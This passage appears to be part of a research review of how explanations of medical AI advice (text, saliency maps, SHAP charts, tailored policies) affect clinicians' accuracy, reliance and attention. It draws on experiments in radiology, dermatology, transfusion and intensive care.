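Text and a map together helped when good explanations came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice. In these cases, people were right about 84% of the time with both forms, 79% with a map alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone. This advantage remained after a correction for the number of comparisons, though some of the study's other effects disappeared.

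A possible reason is that a doctor who sees both the text and the map can check one against the other. If the text describes fluid at the base of the right lung but the map highlights the left shoulder, at least one of them must be wrong.

When the explanations did not match the advice, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination by 3.9, though the second drop could be due to chance. A hospital can't show the combination only when it will help, because it would have to know in advance which advice was wrong. But before buying the software, it could have radiologists rate a sample of explanations to find out how often they get worse when the diagnosis is wrong.

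### Decision times and preferences

| Display | Seconds per X-ray | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 36.0 | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| With saliency map | 39.6 | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |
| With text | 42.8 | **1.85** | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| With both | 43.1 | 2.05 | **40.0%** | 8.9% |

Showing text and a map together added about seven seconds to each decision, or nine and a half minutes over 80 X-rays. Almost all of the extra time went on the text. Adding a map to the text took only another 0.3 seconds, which could be due to chance, so a developer who already shows text would save almost no time by leaving out the map. Participants had no time limit, and the averages exclude the 5.1% of cases that took more than two minutes.

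People spent no more time on poor explanations than on good ones. If they had studied the explanations closely, they would probably have slowed down when something didn't fit. They may instead have formed a quick impression of whether the explanation looked right.

Text alone had the best average rank, although slightly more people put the combination first. Participants also rated text highest on all five qualities the researchers asked about, and they judged the model with text to be more accurate than the one with saliency maps, although both used the same classifier. Their trust in the text may explain why they followed it too often. The saliency maps were unpopular, but they slowed people down less and led to fewer mistakes when the advice was wrong.

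Staff in the neonatal unit, by contrast, preferred graphs but made better decisions with text. Familiarity could explain both preferences, because neonatal staff look at line graphs all day and doctors are used to getting X-ray findings as written reports. A staff vote would not have been a reliable way to choose the display in either study.

Asking about each explanation separately doesn't solve this problem. After every X-ray, Kayser and colleagues asked participants how useful the explanation had been for telling whether the AI was right. Participants gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, and the gap was larger for text than for maps. A high usefulness rating may therefore partly reflect agreement with the AI.

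### Words added to a SHAP chart

Surgeons and physicians who order blood before an operation have to choose a quantity, so researchers can measure how much advice changes their choice. Hur and colleagues measured this with 63 clinicians in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). The clinicians decided on each written case, saw the software's advice and decided again. They worked through six cases with the result alone, six with the result and a SHAP chart, and six with the result, the chart and a written clinical interpretation, in an order that varied between participants.

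The measure of acceptance is weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first decision and the advice. If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the software recommends six and she settles on four, she has moved two units out of a possible four, for a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

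| Display | Weight of advice | Usability out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Result alone | 0.50 | 60.3 |
| Result and SHAP chart | 0.61 | 68.5 |
| Result, chart and clinical interpretation | 0.73 | 72.7 |

An explanation that leads clinicians to follow a recommendation more closely can look successful even when it makes their decisions less accurate. The surgeon who first planned two units and saw a recommendation of six would order four units with a weight of 0.50 and about 4.9 with a weight of 0.73. If the patient turns out to need six, the fuller explanation has reduced the shortfall from two units to about one, but if the patient needs only two, it has increased the excess from two units to almost three.

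In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, text made people agree more with both right and wrong suggestions. The same may have happened here, but researchers can't tell from a measure of acceptance. To find out, they would have to include recommendations they knew were wrong and report how often clinicians followed them.

The third display showed the interpretation alongside the chart, so the interpretation might have worked just as well alone, or it might have worked only because it helped clinicians read the chart. Testing a fourth display with the interpretation but no chart could have shown which was true.

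The extra material did not seem to make the screen feel cluttered, since clinicians rated all three displays almost equally low for unnecessary complexity. The average weight rose more among senior staff, from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.73 with the full display, than among doctors in training, who went from 0.51 to 0.73. Emergency clinicians went from 0.43 to 0.83, while surgical staff went only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance. These groups are small, so it would be better to test the differences in a larger study than to tailor explanations to them now.

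*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) comes closer to separating the effect of text from that of content. Medical students and members of the public saw explanations, as charts or text, made by SHAP or by Occlusion-1, a simpler method that measures how a prediction changes when one input is removed. Participants found Occlusion-1 easier to understand and trusted it more, but when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 text over the SHAP chart. They concluded that much of the apparent difference between the methods was a preference for text. Like acceptance, a feeling of understanding does not show that people made better decisions.

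### Newer comparisons

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) is a smaller survey that comes closest to repeating the chest X-ray experiment. Its 33 participants, who were doctors and medical students, saw a saliency map, a box around the suspicious area, a written report, a chatbot conversation and combinations of these. They rated a box with a report highest but gave poor ratings to a saliency map with a chatbot, so "text and image together" is too broad a category to recommend. A saliency map can spread colour over much of the lung instead of clearly marking one area, as a box does.

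The survey is weak evidence about errors because participants saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis with each display. One difficult X-ray could have decided the result. Across the displays, participants trusted half of the wrong diagnoses. The saliency map led to the most wrong answers, but in Kayser and colleagues' much larger experiment, maps led to fewer mistakes than text when the advice was wrong. Even with the popular box and report, 32% of participants' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

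In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence the same and changed only its arrangement. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, choosing from three possible answers for each. They had up to 90 seconds to read each case before they saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation. The AI made more mistakes in half of the sessions than in the other half.

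| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses | Seconds | Workload | Trust out of 5 | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | **6.9** | 4.1 | 5 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | **106** | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 7.9 | **4.2** | 8 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly, but nearly all answers were correct, so the cases were probably too easy to reveal a difference. The format of the explanation clearly affected effort and speed. Doctors were slowest with flowcharts, and decision trees, which show how each answer narrows down the diagnosis, took the least effort. Doctors trusted highlighted text most and chose it most often, partly because they already knew it from chatbots. It took more effort than a decision tree, however. They trusted tables least but were fast with them.

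The fastest format also depended on how reliable the AI was. When the AI was more reliable, doctors were fastest with the decision tree, at 79 seconds. When it was less reliable, they were fastest with the table, at 91 seconds, and took 107 seconds with the tree. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time verifying the advice. If so, the slower display may have been more useful in those sessions, and a hospital that chose a format by speed alone could discourage necessary checking.

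### Which form suits which task

A mark on an image has an advantage over words when the task is to find something in the image. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which adding saliency maps to AI advice raised radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points. The radiologists became better both at following correct predictions and at overruling wrong ones. The contrast with the breast study, where the task was to classify a lump rather than locate it, is consistent with the theory of cognitive fit.

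A picture can still help with a diagnosis if it shows the features that distinguish one disease from another. For example, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found more evidence for explanations that use medical concepts or similar cases than for saliency maps and related methods. They link the maps more clearly to better opinions of the software than to better decisions, and they describe the research as methodologically fragile.

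The case for text is strongest when a clinician has to combine several measurements and decide what to do. Neonatal staff chose better actions when someone had already described how the measurements changed together. The graphs should still be available, because a summary can omit a faulty sensor or an event that its writer considered unimportant.

To judge whether a named disease is present on an X-ray, a doctor has to both find the abnormality and decide what it means. Text with a map is the best-supported choice for this task, provided the explanations tend to get worse when the diagnosis is wrong. Text alone is riskier where a false alarm could lead to harmful treatment, such as strong drugs for bleeding that the patient doesn't have.

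There is less evidence on decisions about quantities, such as units of blood or drug doses. Hur and colleagues show that clinicians move further towards the AI's recommendation when they see a chart with words than when they see a chart alone. That might be enough for a hospital that wants staff to adopt well-tested software, but there is no evidence yet that staff would notice a recommendation for three times the correct amount.

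## Experiments on tailoring explanations to the user

In Hur and colleagues' experiment on ordering blood, the fullest explanation seemed to sway emergency clinicians much more than surgical staff. Tailoring reduces mistakes only when different users do best with different explanations, so differences like this, though a common argument for tailoring, aren't enough by themselves. If a junior doctor makes twice as many mistakes as a specialist, but both make the fewest with a text explanation, the hospital should show both of them the text.

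In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested personalized help on simulated users whose strengths and weaknesses were copied from real participants. Personalizing the help had a clear advantage only for users who needed different kinds of help on different topics. Users who did equally well with every kind of help gained nothing.

### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

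The best evidence on whether people with different expertise need different explanations comes from dermatology. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. It reports an experiment in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians each judged 12 photographs of skin, with and without AI advice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or to see them with a saliency map, three similar images or a text explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images.

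The lay people had to decide whether a spot was melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two. With its advice, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display:

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With saliency map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
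| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text | **+7.7** | **+13.4** | **−21.1** |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This suggests that the explanations mostly made people more willing to follow the AI's advice, without making them better at judging it. The differences in the first column could be due to chance, but when the AI was wrong, the extra harm from text compared with the prediction alone was statistically significant.

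Text did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, text beats the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, provided all mistakes are equally bad. But mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole may delay cancer treatment, while the opposite mistake leads to worry and an unnecessary appointment. Most of the AI's benefit came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points, compared with only about one point for melanomas.

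Lay people were also poor judges of the text explanations. Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, people gained about 12 points more with text than with a saliency map, and nine more than with similar images. Unlike poor text, a confusing map seems to have discouraged people from following correct advice.

The way Xu and colleagues produced the text may have made it more persuasive. They gave GPT-4V the photograph and the AI's diagnosis and told it to list the reasons for that diagnosis, using only criteria it was certain of. It produced a confident case for every diagnosis, including the wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Text that also gave reasons for doubt might have misled fewer people, so the experiment is evidence about one-sided text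 in particular.

### Were the physicians harder to mislead?

The physicians had a much harder task because each photograph could show any of 34 conditions, and they had to type their own diagnoses, up to three per photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the text by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four displays. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed.

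Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. However, wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and the physicians had few right answers to lose. They were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not drop by 21 points, as it could for lay people who were right 70% of the time. If a physician mistakes Lyme disease for eczema and the AI then persuades her that it is psoriasis, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy is unchanged. To measure resistance, researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

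The physicians' smaller gain from text is also uncertain, because the preprint reports that the 8.1-point difference from the prediction alone could be due to chance. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures and conclusion for the journal version. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports for MIT that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but a difference that could be due to chance gives a hospital little reason to remove its explanations.

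Text explanations may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague or order another test.

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the students as "noticeably more deferential to incorrect AI advice". This is better evidence that expertise matters, because both groups judged the same kinds of cases.

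However, this measure of deference doesn't distinguish physicians who follow advice too readily from those who know little about skin disease. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of those cases would get them all wrong about three times out of four, and would therefore count as deferential.

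The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people did worst without help. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time unaided, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. But a lay person who ignores the AI and is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance of missing both of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 4% for someone who is right 80% of the time. Low skill alone therefore makes a person more likely to be labelled deferential. The people who most need help may well be the easiest to mislead, as Xu and colleagues warn, but this comparison probably exaggerates the pattern.

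Text was the best display for lay people and the worst for physicians. Such a reversal would justify tailoring, and it fits the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices hinders experts. But the physicians' ranking may be due to chance, and the two groups also did different tasks and read different texts. The researchers had told GPT-4V to write for "a lay person" in one study and for a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology in the other, so each group saw only the text tailored to it. A direct test of tailoring would give each version to half of each group, with the same photographs.

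Experts also differ from one another. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 34 of the 76 dermatologists became more accurate when the AI explained its predictions, 20 became less accurate and 22 did not change. Those 20 may have done worse by chance, since anyone's score can fall from one set of images to the next. Before concluding that software should hide the explanations from them, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the same dermatologists to see whether the same people did worse again.

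### Advice before the first diagnosis

Half of Xu and colleagues' participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's advice from the start and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. By the second answer, the two orders led to about the same accuracy, both for lay people and for physicians.

Seeing the advice first may still have made people more deferential. With the text display, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, the largest increase for any display. The crude label is less of a problem here because the researchers assigned the order at random, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. But each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so four people account for the increase. Among lay people the average increase was 8.4 points, which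 could be due to chance.

The researchers now describe this result more cautiously, which fits the evidence better. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. In the journal abstract, which Stanford's *All Publications* reproduces, they write only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

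Xu and colleagues also propose tailoring the explanation to what the clinician has just decided. If her first diagnosis agrees with the AI's, she would get a short reason. If it differs, she would get more evidence, such as similar cases or features that conflict with the diagnosis. This needs no guesses about her personality or reading habits, but she has to take time to decide first, and she gets the least information when she and the AI make the same mistake.

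### Four ways to choose an explanation

The simplest method is a fixed rule that chooses the explanation by the user's role. A hospital might give doctors a SHAP chart, nurses a short text and patients a longer one in ordinary language. Staff can learn the rule and predict what the software will show. But people in the same role may know very different things.

Showing colleagues different explanations can also confuse them when they discuss a patient. Suppose the nurse's text about the surgical patient mentions her fast breathing, while the doctor's chart shows only the two largest contributions, lactate and respiratory rate, as unlabelled icons. They could think the software has issued two warnings, and treat one prediction as two pieces of evidence. Designers could reduce this risk by giving everyone the same core facts, such as the probability and the main measurements, and tailoring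 only what follows. Each person should also be able to open the version a colleague saw.

A second method is to let users choose their own explanation settings. The software then doesn't have to infer what they need, but people may choose what they like over what helps them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their own confidence. Either effect could lead users to leave explanations on whether or not they helped. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants rated text explanations highest even though these made them accept more wrong advice.

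Software can instead build a model of each user from past behaviour, such as how quickly she reads, how often she opens the details and how often she accepts wrong advice. This could be more accurate than relying on her job title, but it raises a privacy problem because a record of the mistakes a doctor fails to notice is also a record of her performance, which a manager or a patient's lawyer might want to see. If she expects that, she may make decisions that look good in the record, which would make the model less accurate. Before using such a model, a hospital should decide who can see the data and when to delete them.

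The most ambitious method is a policy, a rule that predicts how well each available explanation would work for this user and this case, and picks the best. Bhatt and colleagues' policy picks the kind of help with the lowest predicted error. For urgent decisions it makes sense to add time and other costs:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left[\, r_a(x,h) + \lambda\, t_a(x,h) + c_a \,\right]$$

Here $r_a(x,h)$ is the chance that user $h$ decides case $x$ wrongly with explanation $a$, and $t_a(x,h)$ is the time the user needs to read it. $\lambda$ is the harm of a minute's delay relative to that of a mistake, and $c_a$ covers any other drawback, such as interrupting a senior colleague.

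Suppose the software must choose among three explanations of its sepsis warning for a junior doctor and an intensive care specialist. The numbers below are invented, and $c_a$ is zero. Lower scores are better.

| Doctor | Explanation | Mistakes per 100 decisions | Minutes | Score if a minute costs 4 | Score if a minute costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Bare warning | 20 | 0.1 | 20.4 | **22.0** |
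| Junior | SHAP chart | 18 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| Junior | Text | 13 | 0.6 | **15.4** | 25.0 |
| Specialist | Bare warning | 10 | 0.1 | 10.4 | **12.0** |
| Specialist | SHAP chart | 8 | 0.3 | **9.2** | 14.0 |
| Specialist | Text | 9 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 19.0 |

If a minute's delay is as harmful as four mistakes per 100 decisions, the junior doctor should get the text and the specialist should get the chart. If it is as harmful as 20 mistakes per 100, both should get the bare warning. Greater urgency can therefore shorten the explanation and remove the benefit of tailoring it to the doctor.

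Even when there is time, the benefit of tailoring is modest in this example. If the hospital has equal numbers of both kinds of doctor, perfect tailoring improves the average score from 13.2, the score when everyone gets the text, to 12.3. As with the drone alerts, wrong guesses about the user can cancel the benefit, here once the software misidentifies more than about 28% of each group.

### How software learns a policy

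In practice nobody knows the error rates in the table, so the software must estimate them. A bandit algorithm does this by trying different options and gradually favouring those that work. Bhatt and colleagues' bandit first assumes a 50% chance of error with every kind of help. After each decision it stores the case, the help it gave and whether the user was right. When a new case arrives, one version of the algorithm finds the most similar past cases and averages the user's errors on them, separately for each kind of help. It sometimes tries an option it has little data on, because a few unlucky decisions could otherwise make it abandon a good option permanently.

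Reinforcement learning can also take into account how help now affects later decisions. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used it to balance two goals:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\,p + w\,d$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the person decides the current case correctly and 0 if not, and $d$ is 1 if they later answer a test question correctly without help and 0 if not. The weight $w$ sets how much learning matters. A hospital might set it to zero during an emergency and raise it for training sessions.

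### Did learned policies beat one kind of help for everyone?

Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose between two sets of exercises for fictional characters, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. The software could give no help, a recommendation with a reason, the reason alone, or a button that revealed both. When its recommendation was wrong, the reason was true but irrelevant. For example, it might give running's intensity as the reason for recommending it to someone who wanted flexibility.

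The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people who got these kinds of help at random. They used these data to learn separate policies for people who scored low and high on need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying mental effort. They then tested the policies on 316 new people, and later on another 964.

In both experiments, people made more correct decisions with the policies that aimed for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and a reason. In the second experiment, these policies also beat always giving the reason alone and choosing the help at random. Some groups did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, for example, people high in need for cognition got 75% of decisions right, compared with 71.4% for the AI.

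But the researchers gave the policies information that no real system could have, namely whether the AI was right about each case. The policies learned to show the recommendation when it was right and usually to hide it when it was wrong. If real software could detect that its recommendation was wrong, it could simply correct it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that this setup is unrealistic but say it made the experiment easier to interpret. A real system could hide low-confidence advice, but it would then hide some good advice and still show some high-confidence mistakes.

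The results are good evidence for adapting help to the case, but weak evidence for adapting it to the person. The best policies for accuracy did not differ significantly between the two personality groups. When the researchers shuffled the personality labels 1,000 times and learned new policies each time, about 10% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one. Everyone also got the policy made for their own group, so the experiments can't show whether people would have done worse with the other group's.

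Personality mattered more for learning. The learned policies more often gave people low in need for cognition a reason without a recommendation, so they had to work out the answer themselves. In the first experiment, these people learned more than similar people given the accuracy policy, but the second experiment did not replicate the result. People low in need for cognition also learned more when they always got the reason alone than when they got a recommendation and a reason, but they followed wrong advice more often. Because of that risk, using such explanations to train junior doctors would be hard to justify when they are treating real patients.

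There may also have been too little data to find the best help for each kind of person. The policies distinguished 64 situations, based on the person's personality, knowledge and record, the topic, and whether the AI was right. Each situation had four possible kinds of help, so the 142 people supplied an average of only about 13 decisions for each combination of situation and help.

Bhatt and colleagues tested their bandit on 80 people. Thirty of them classified pictures of animals, either unaided or with a model's prediction or the consensus of other people. The researchers had made the model reliable for deer and cats, and the consensus reliable for horses and frogs. The nearest-neighbour version of the bandit learned this and led to fewer mistakes than any fixed kind of help or a shared policy built from ten earlier participants. However, the design made success likely, because no single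 kind of help could work for every animal.

The other 50 people answered questions on computer science, biology, mathematics and American foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer. Most did better with the model, so the personalised policies performed only as well as always showing its answer. The policies learned to hide the model's mathematics answers from some people who were good at mathematics, which was sensible because the model was weak at it. This task is closer to ordinary work, where one kind of help may suit nearly everyone.

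Both tasks compared sources of advice rather than explanations of the same advice. They also gave the software far more feedback than a hospital could. Participants made 60 or 100 decisions in a single session, and the software received immediate feedback on whether each was right. The researchers measured performance on the last ten decisions, after most of the learning was over. A doctor who sees three sepsis warnings a week would need about five months to reach 60, and she may never learn whether some of those patients had sepsis. The bandit would also sometimes have to show her explanations that it predicted would work badly, while she treated real patients. Buçinca and colleagues trained their system on stored data partly to avoid that risk.

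### Traits, habits and trust

Personality has so far predicted little about how people rely on AI, so a personality questionnaire is not yet a quick way to personalise explanations. The stable tendency to overrely that Swaroop and colleagues found in the alien puzzles was only marginally related to personality traits. Past behaviour is a better guide, but Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, found signs that people learn different ways of using AI depending on what help they saw earlier. Software that adapts to a doctor's habits may therefore change the habits it measures.

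Need for cognition seems to predict whether people look at optional help. In Buçinca and colleagues' data, people low in the trait pressed the button to reveal the AI's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. This is another reason to be careful with user settings and layered explanations.

Results from tutoring software are more encouraging. In *Personalizing Explanations of AI-Driven Hints to Users' Cognitive Abilities*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) redesigned a program's explanations of its hints for students with low need for cognition and low conscientiousness, who tended to ignore the explanations. These students used the redesigned explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more. This is direct evidence that an explanation designed for a particular kind of user can help that user. But if the redesign would also help other students, the program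 should show it to everyone.

Trust varies from one decision to the next, so it could be a better basis for tailoring than personality. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked lay people to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose written cases. Each person answered 30 problems, first alone and then again after seeing a simulated AI's advice. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

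Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they followed its advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which combines overreliance and underreliance, by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause reduced overreliance but not underreliance.

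This is a better aim than keeping trust high, as some of Fernando and colleagues' rules would do, because it also makes overconfident users more doubtful. But like those rules, it could push a doctor to trust software that has become less reliable. In the experiment, the calibrated AI was right 71% of the time, so encouraging doubtful users to reconsider its advice usually helped. A hospital would have to keep checking that its own software was still accurate enough for this to help.

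The software would also have to find out how much each doctor trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people after every problem, which would be a nuisance on a busy ward. They also tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, using simple rules and trained models, but neither identified moments of high and low trust accurately enough. Their approach works when people report their trust, but it is not yet clear how software could use it without asking.

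### Whether tailoring made explanations clearer

These experiments measured accuracy, reliance, learning and trust. They reveal little about whether people understood the explanations as intended, except for the tutoring study, which looked at students' understanding of the hints. If people made fewer mistakes with a tailored explanation, it could be because the explanation was clearer, or because it was more persuasive and the AI happened to be right.

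Simple wording can make an explanation easier to read without making the evidence less ambiguous, as Xu and colleagues' text for lay people shows. They told GPT-4V to follow a well-known checklist for melanoma, which includes an asymmetrical shape, an uneven border and several colours. For one unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma, the text included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This is easy to understand, but some harmless moles are lopsided too, so the description fits both diagnoses, and a lay person may not know this. Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

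For a lay reader, it might be more useful to add that harmless moles can also look like this and that only a doctor can tell the difference. Xu suggested something similar to Columbia DBMI, that health software should help patients arrive at an appointment with their observations, remaining uncertainties and questions. This would tailor the explanation to what patients can usefully do, which is decide whether to see a doctor.

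Researchers could measure ambiguity directly by asking people what they think an explanation means before asking for a decision. For example, a lay person might mark the uneven border on the photograph of a mole and estimate how many harmless moles have one. Researchers could then compare the answers for tailored and standard versions of the same explanation. The closest existing test is the drone experiment by Das and colleagues, in which participants' clicks showed which reading they thought a short alert meant.

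## What physicians do with explanations at the bedside

A doctor may understand an explanation when a researcher asks about it but never look at it while treating a patient. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 intensive care physicians looked during simulated ward rounds. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the treatment decisions of all 38 physicians who took part, including the 19 for whom the eye-tracking equipment did not work reliably.

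### Six patients and a screen of advice

The simulated ward had a mannequin to examine, a monitor with working alarms, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, from causes such as pneumonia or an infected heart valve. They were under no time pressure and took about five and a half minutes per patient. After examining each patient, they chose the next hour's doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A 60-inch television then displayed the software's recommended doses and four explanations, and the physicians could keep or change their doses.

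The researchers had invented the recommended doses, which were safe for four of the six patients and dangerously high or low for the other two. One unsafe recommendation was a steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The first patient's recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the software.

The explanations appeared together, one in each corner, and the researchers changed their positions between patients. The table shows how much physicians looked at each one relative to the space it took up in their view. A score of 1 is what chance would produce.

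| Explanation | Looking relative to chance |
|---|---|
| The three past cases that most influenced the software's training | 6.1 |
| The predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death when the dose changes | 5.3 |
| A description in words of how much better the software rated its recommendation than the alternatives | 4.2 |
| The five inputs that most influenced the recommendation | 3.3 |

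### How physicians responded to unsafe advice

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and 29% of the safe ones, if a machine had been about to give the drugs automatically. Including the cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%, which leaves about six of the 76 neither stopped nor referred.

The physicians also looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe. Their eyes settled on it an average of 962 times per patient, compared with 704 times when the advice was safe. Their eyes settled on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

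Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation. But if those averages are for each of the four explanations, the explanations account for about 76 of the 258 extra looks, or roughly 30%. With only 19 physicians, the study was too small to determine whether the explanations got any extra attention.

Physicians didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, because they had already chosen their own doses and an extreme recommendation stood out by comparison. A dose only somewhat too high would be harder to spot, and a doctor might then find the software's reasons more useful.

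The explanations also couldn't have exposed the mistakes, because the researchers used the same four explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. This kept the experiment small enough to run, as Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge. But it means the study tested only whether physicians turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, not whether a good explanation would have helped them.

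Many physicians turned to a colleague when they had doubts. They wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked much more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%). An easy way to reach a senior colleague could help a junior doctor at night more than another paragraph of explanation.

Colleagues can also be wrong. In one of the two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

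### Looking at an explanation and finding it useful

Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but rated the past cases only 1.4. Yet they looked at the past cases the most relative to their size. For all four explanations, physicians' usefulness ratings were unrelated to how often they had looked at the explanation.

One likely reason is that the past cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read, while the list of influential inputs was mostly graphical. People can spend a long time on an explanation because it is hard to read. A hospital that judged explanations by viewing time might therefore keep the one its doctors liked least, while relying on ratings might lead it to keep explanations that doctors barely read.

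Eye tracking records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. It can show the order in which a physician looked at things. It can also show that she never looked at an explanation, which is strong evidence that she didn't use it. It can't show what she understood, or whether she was persuaded, puzzled or distracted. A specialist may also take in a familiar chart at a glance, so a short look doesn't prove that she ignored it.

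Blinking is even harder to interpret. The physicians blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, monitor and chart, compared with 24 while looking at the AI's advice and explanations. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have concentrated less on the software. But they blinked least by far while looking at the paper chart, so part of the difference could come from reading small print.

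Asking physicians to think aloud would supply some of the missing reasons, but Nagendran and colleagues point out that talking can change how people approach a task and adds to their mental load.

Eye movements are more informative when researchers know where the evidence is. In the on-screen experiment reported in Han, Ouyang and colleagues' (2026) *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays. The AI advice they received was wrong a quarter of the time. Half of the participants could open a card describing which part of the image to check and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis or confidence score.

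When the AI was wrong, people who had the card available looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. The card made less difference when the AI was right. People with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for people without it, but Han and colleagues don't treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. They also caution that frequent switching can indicate uncertainty or a demanding display.

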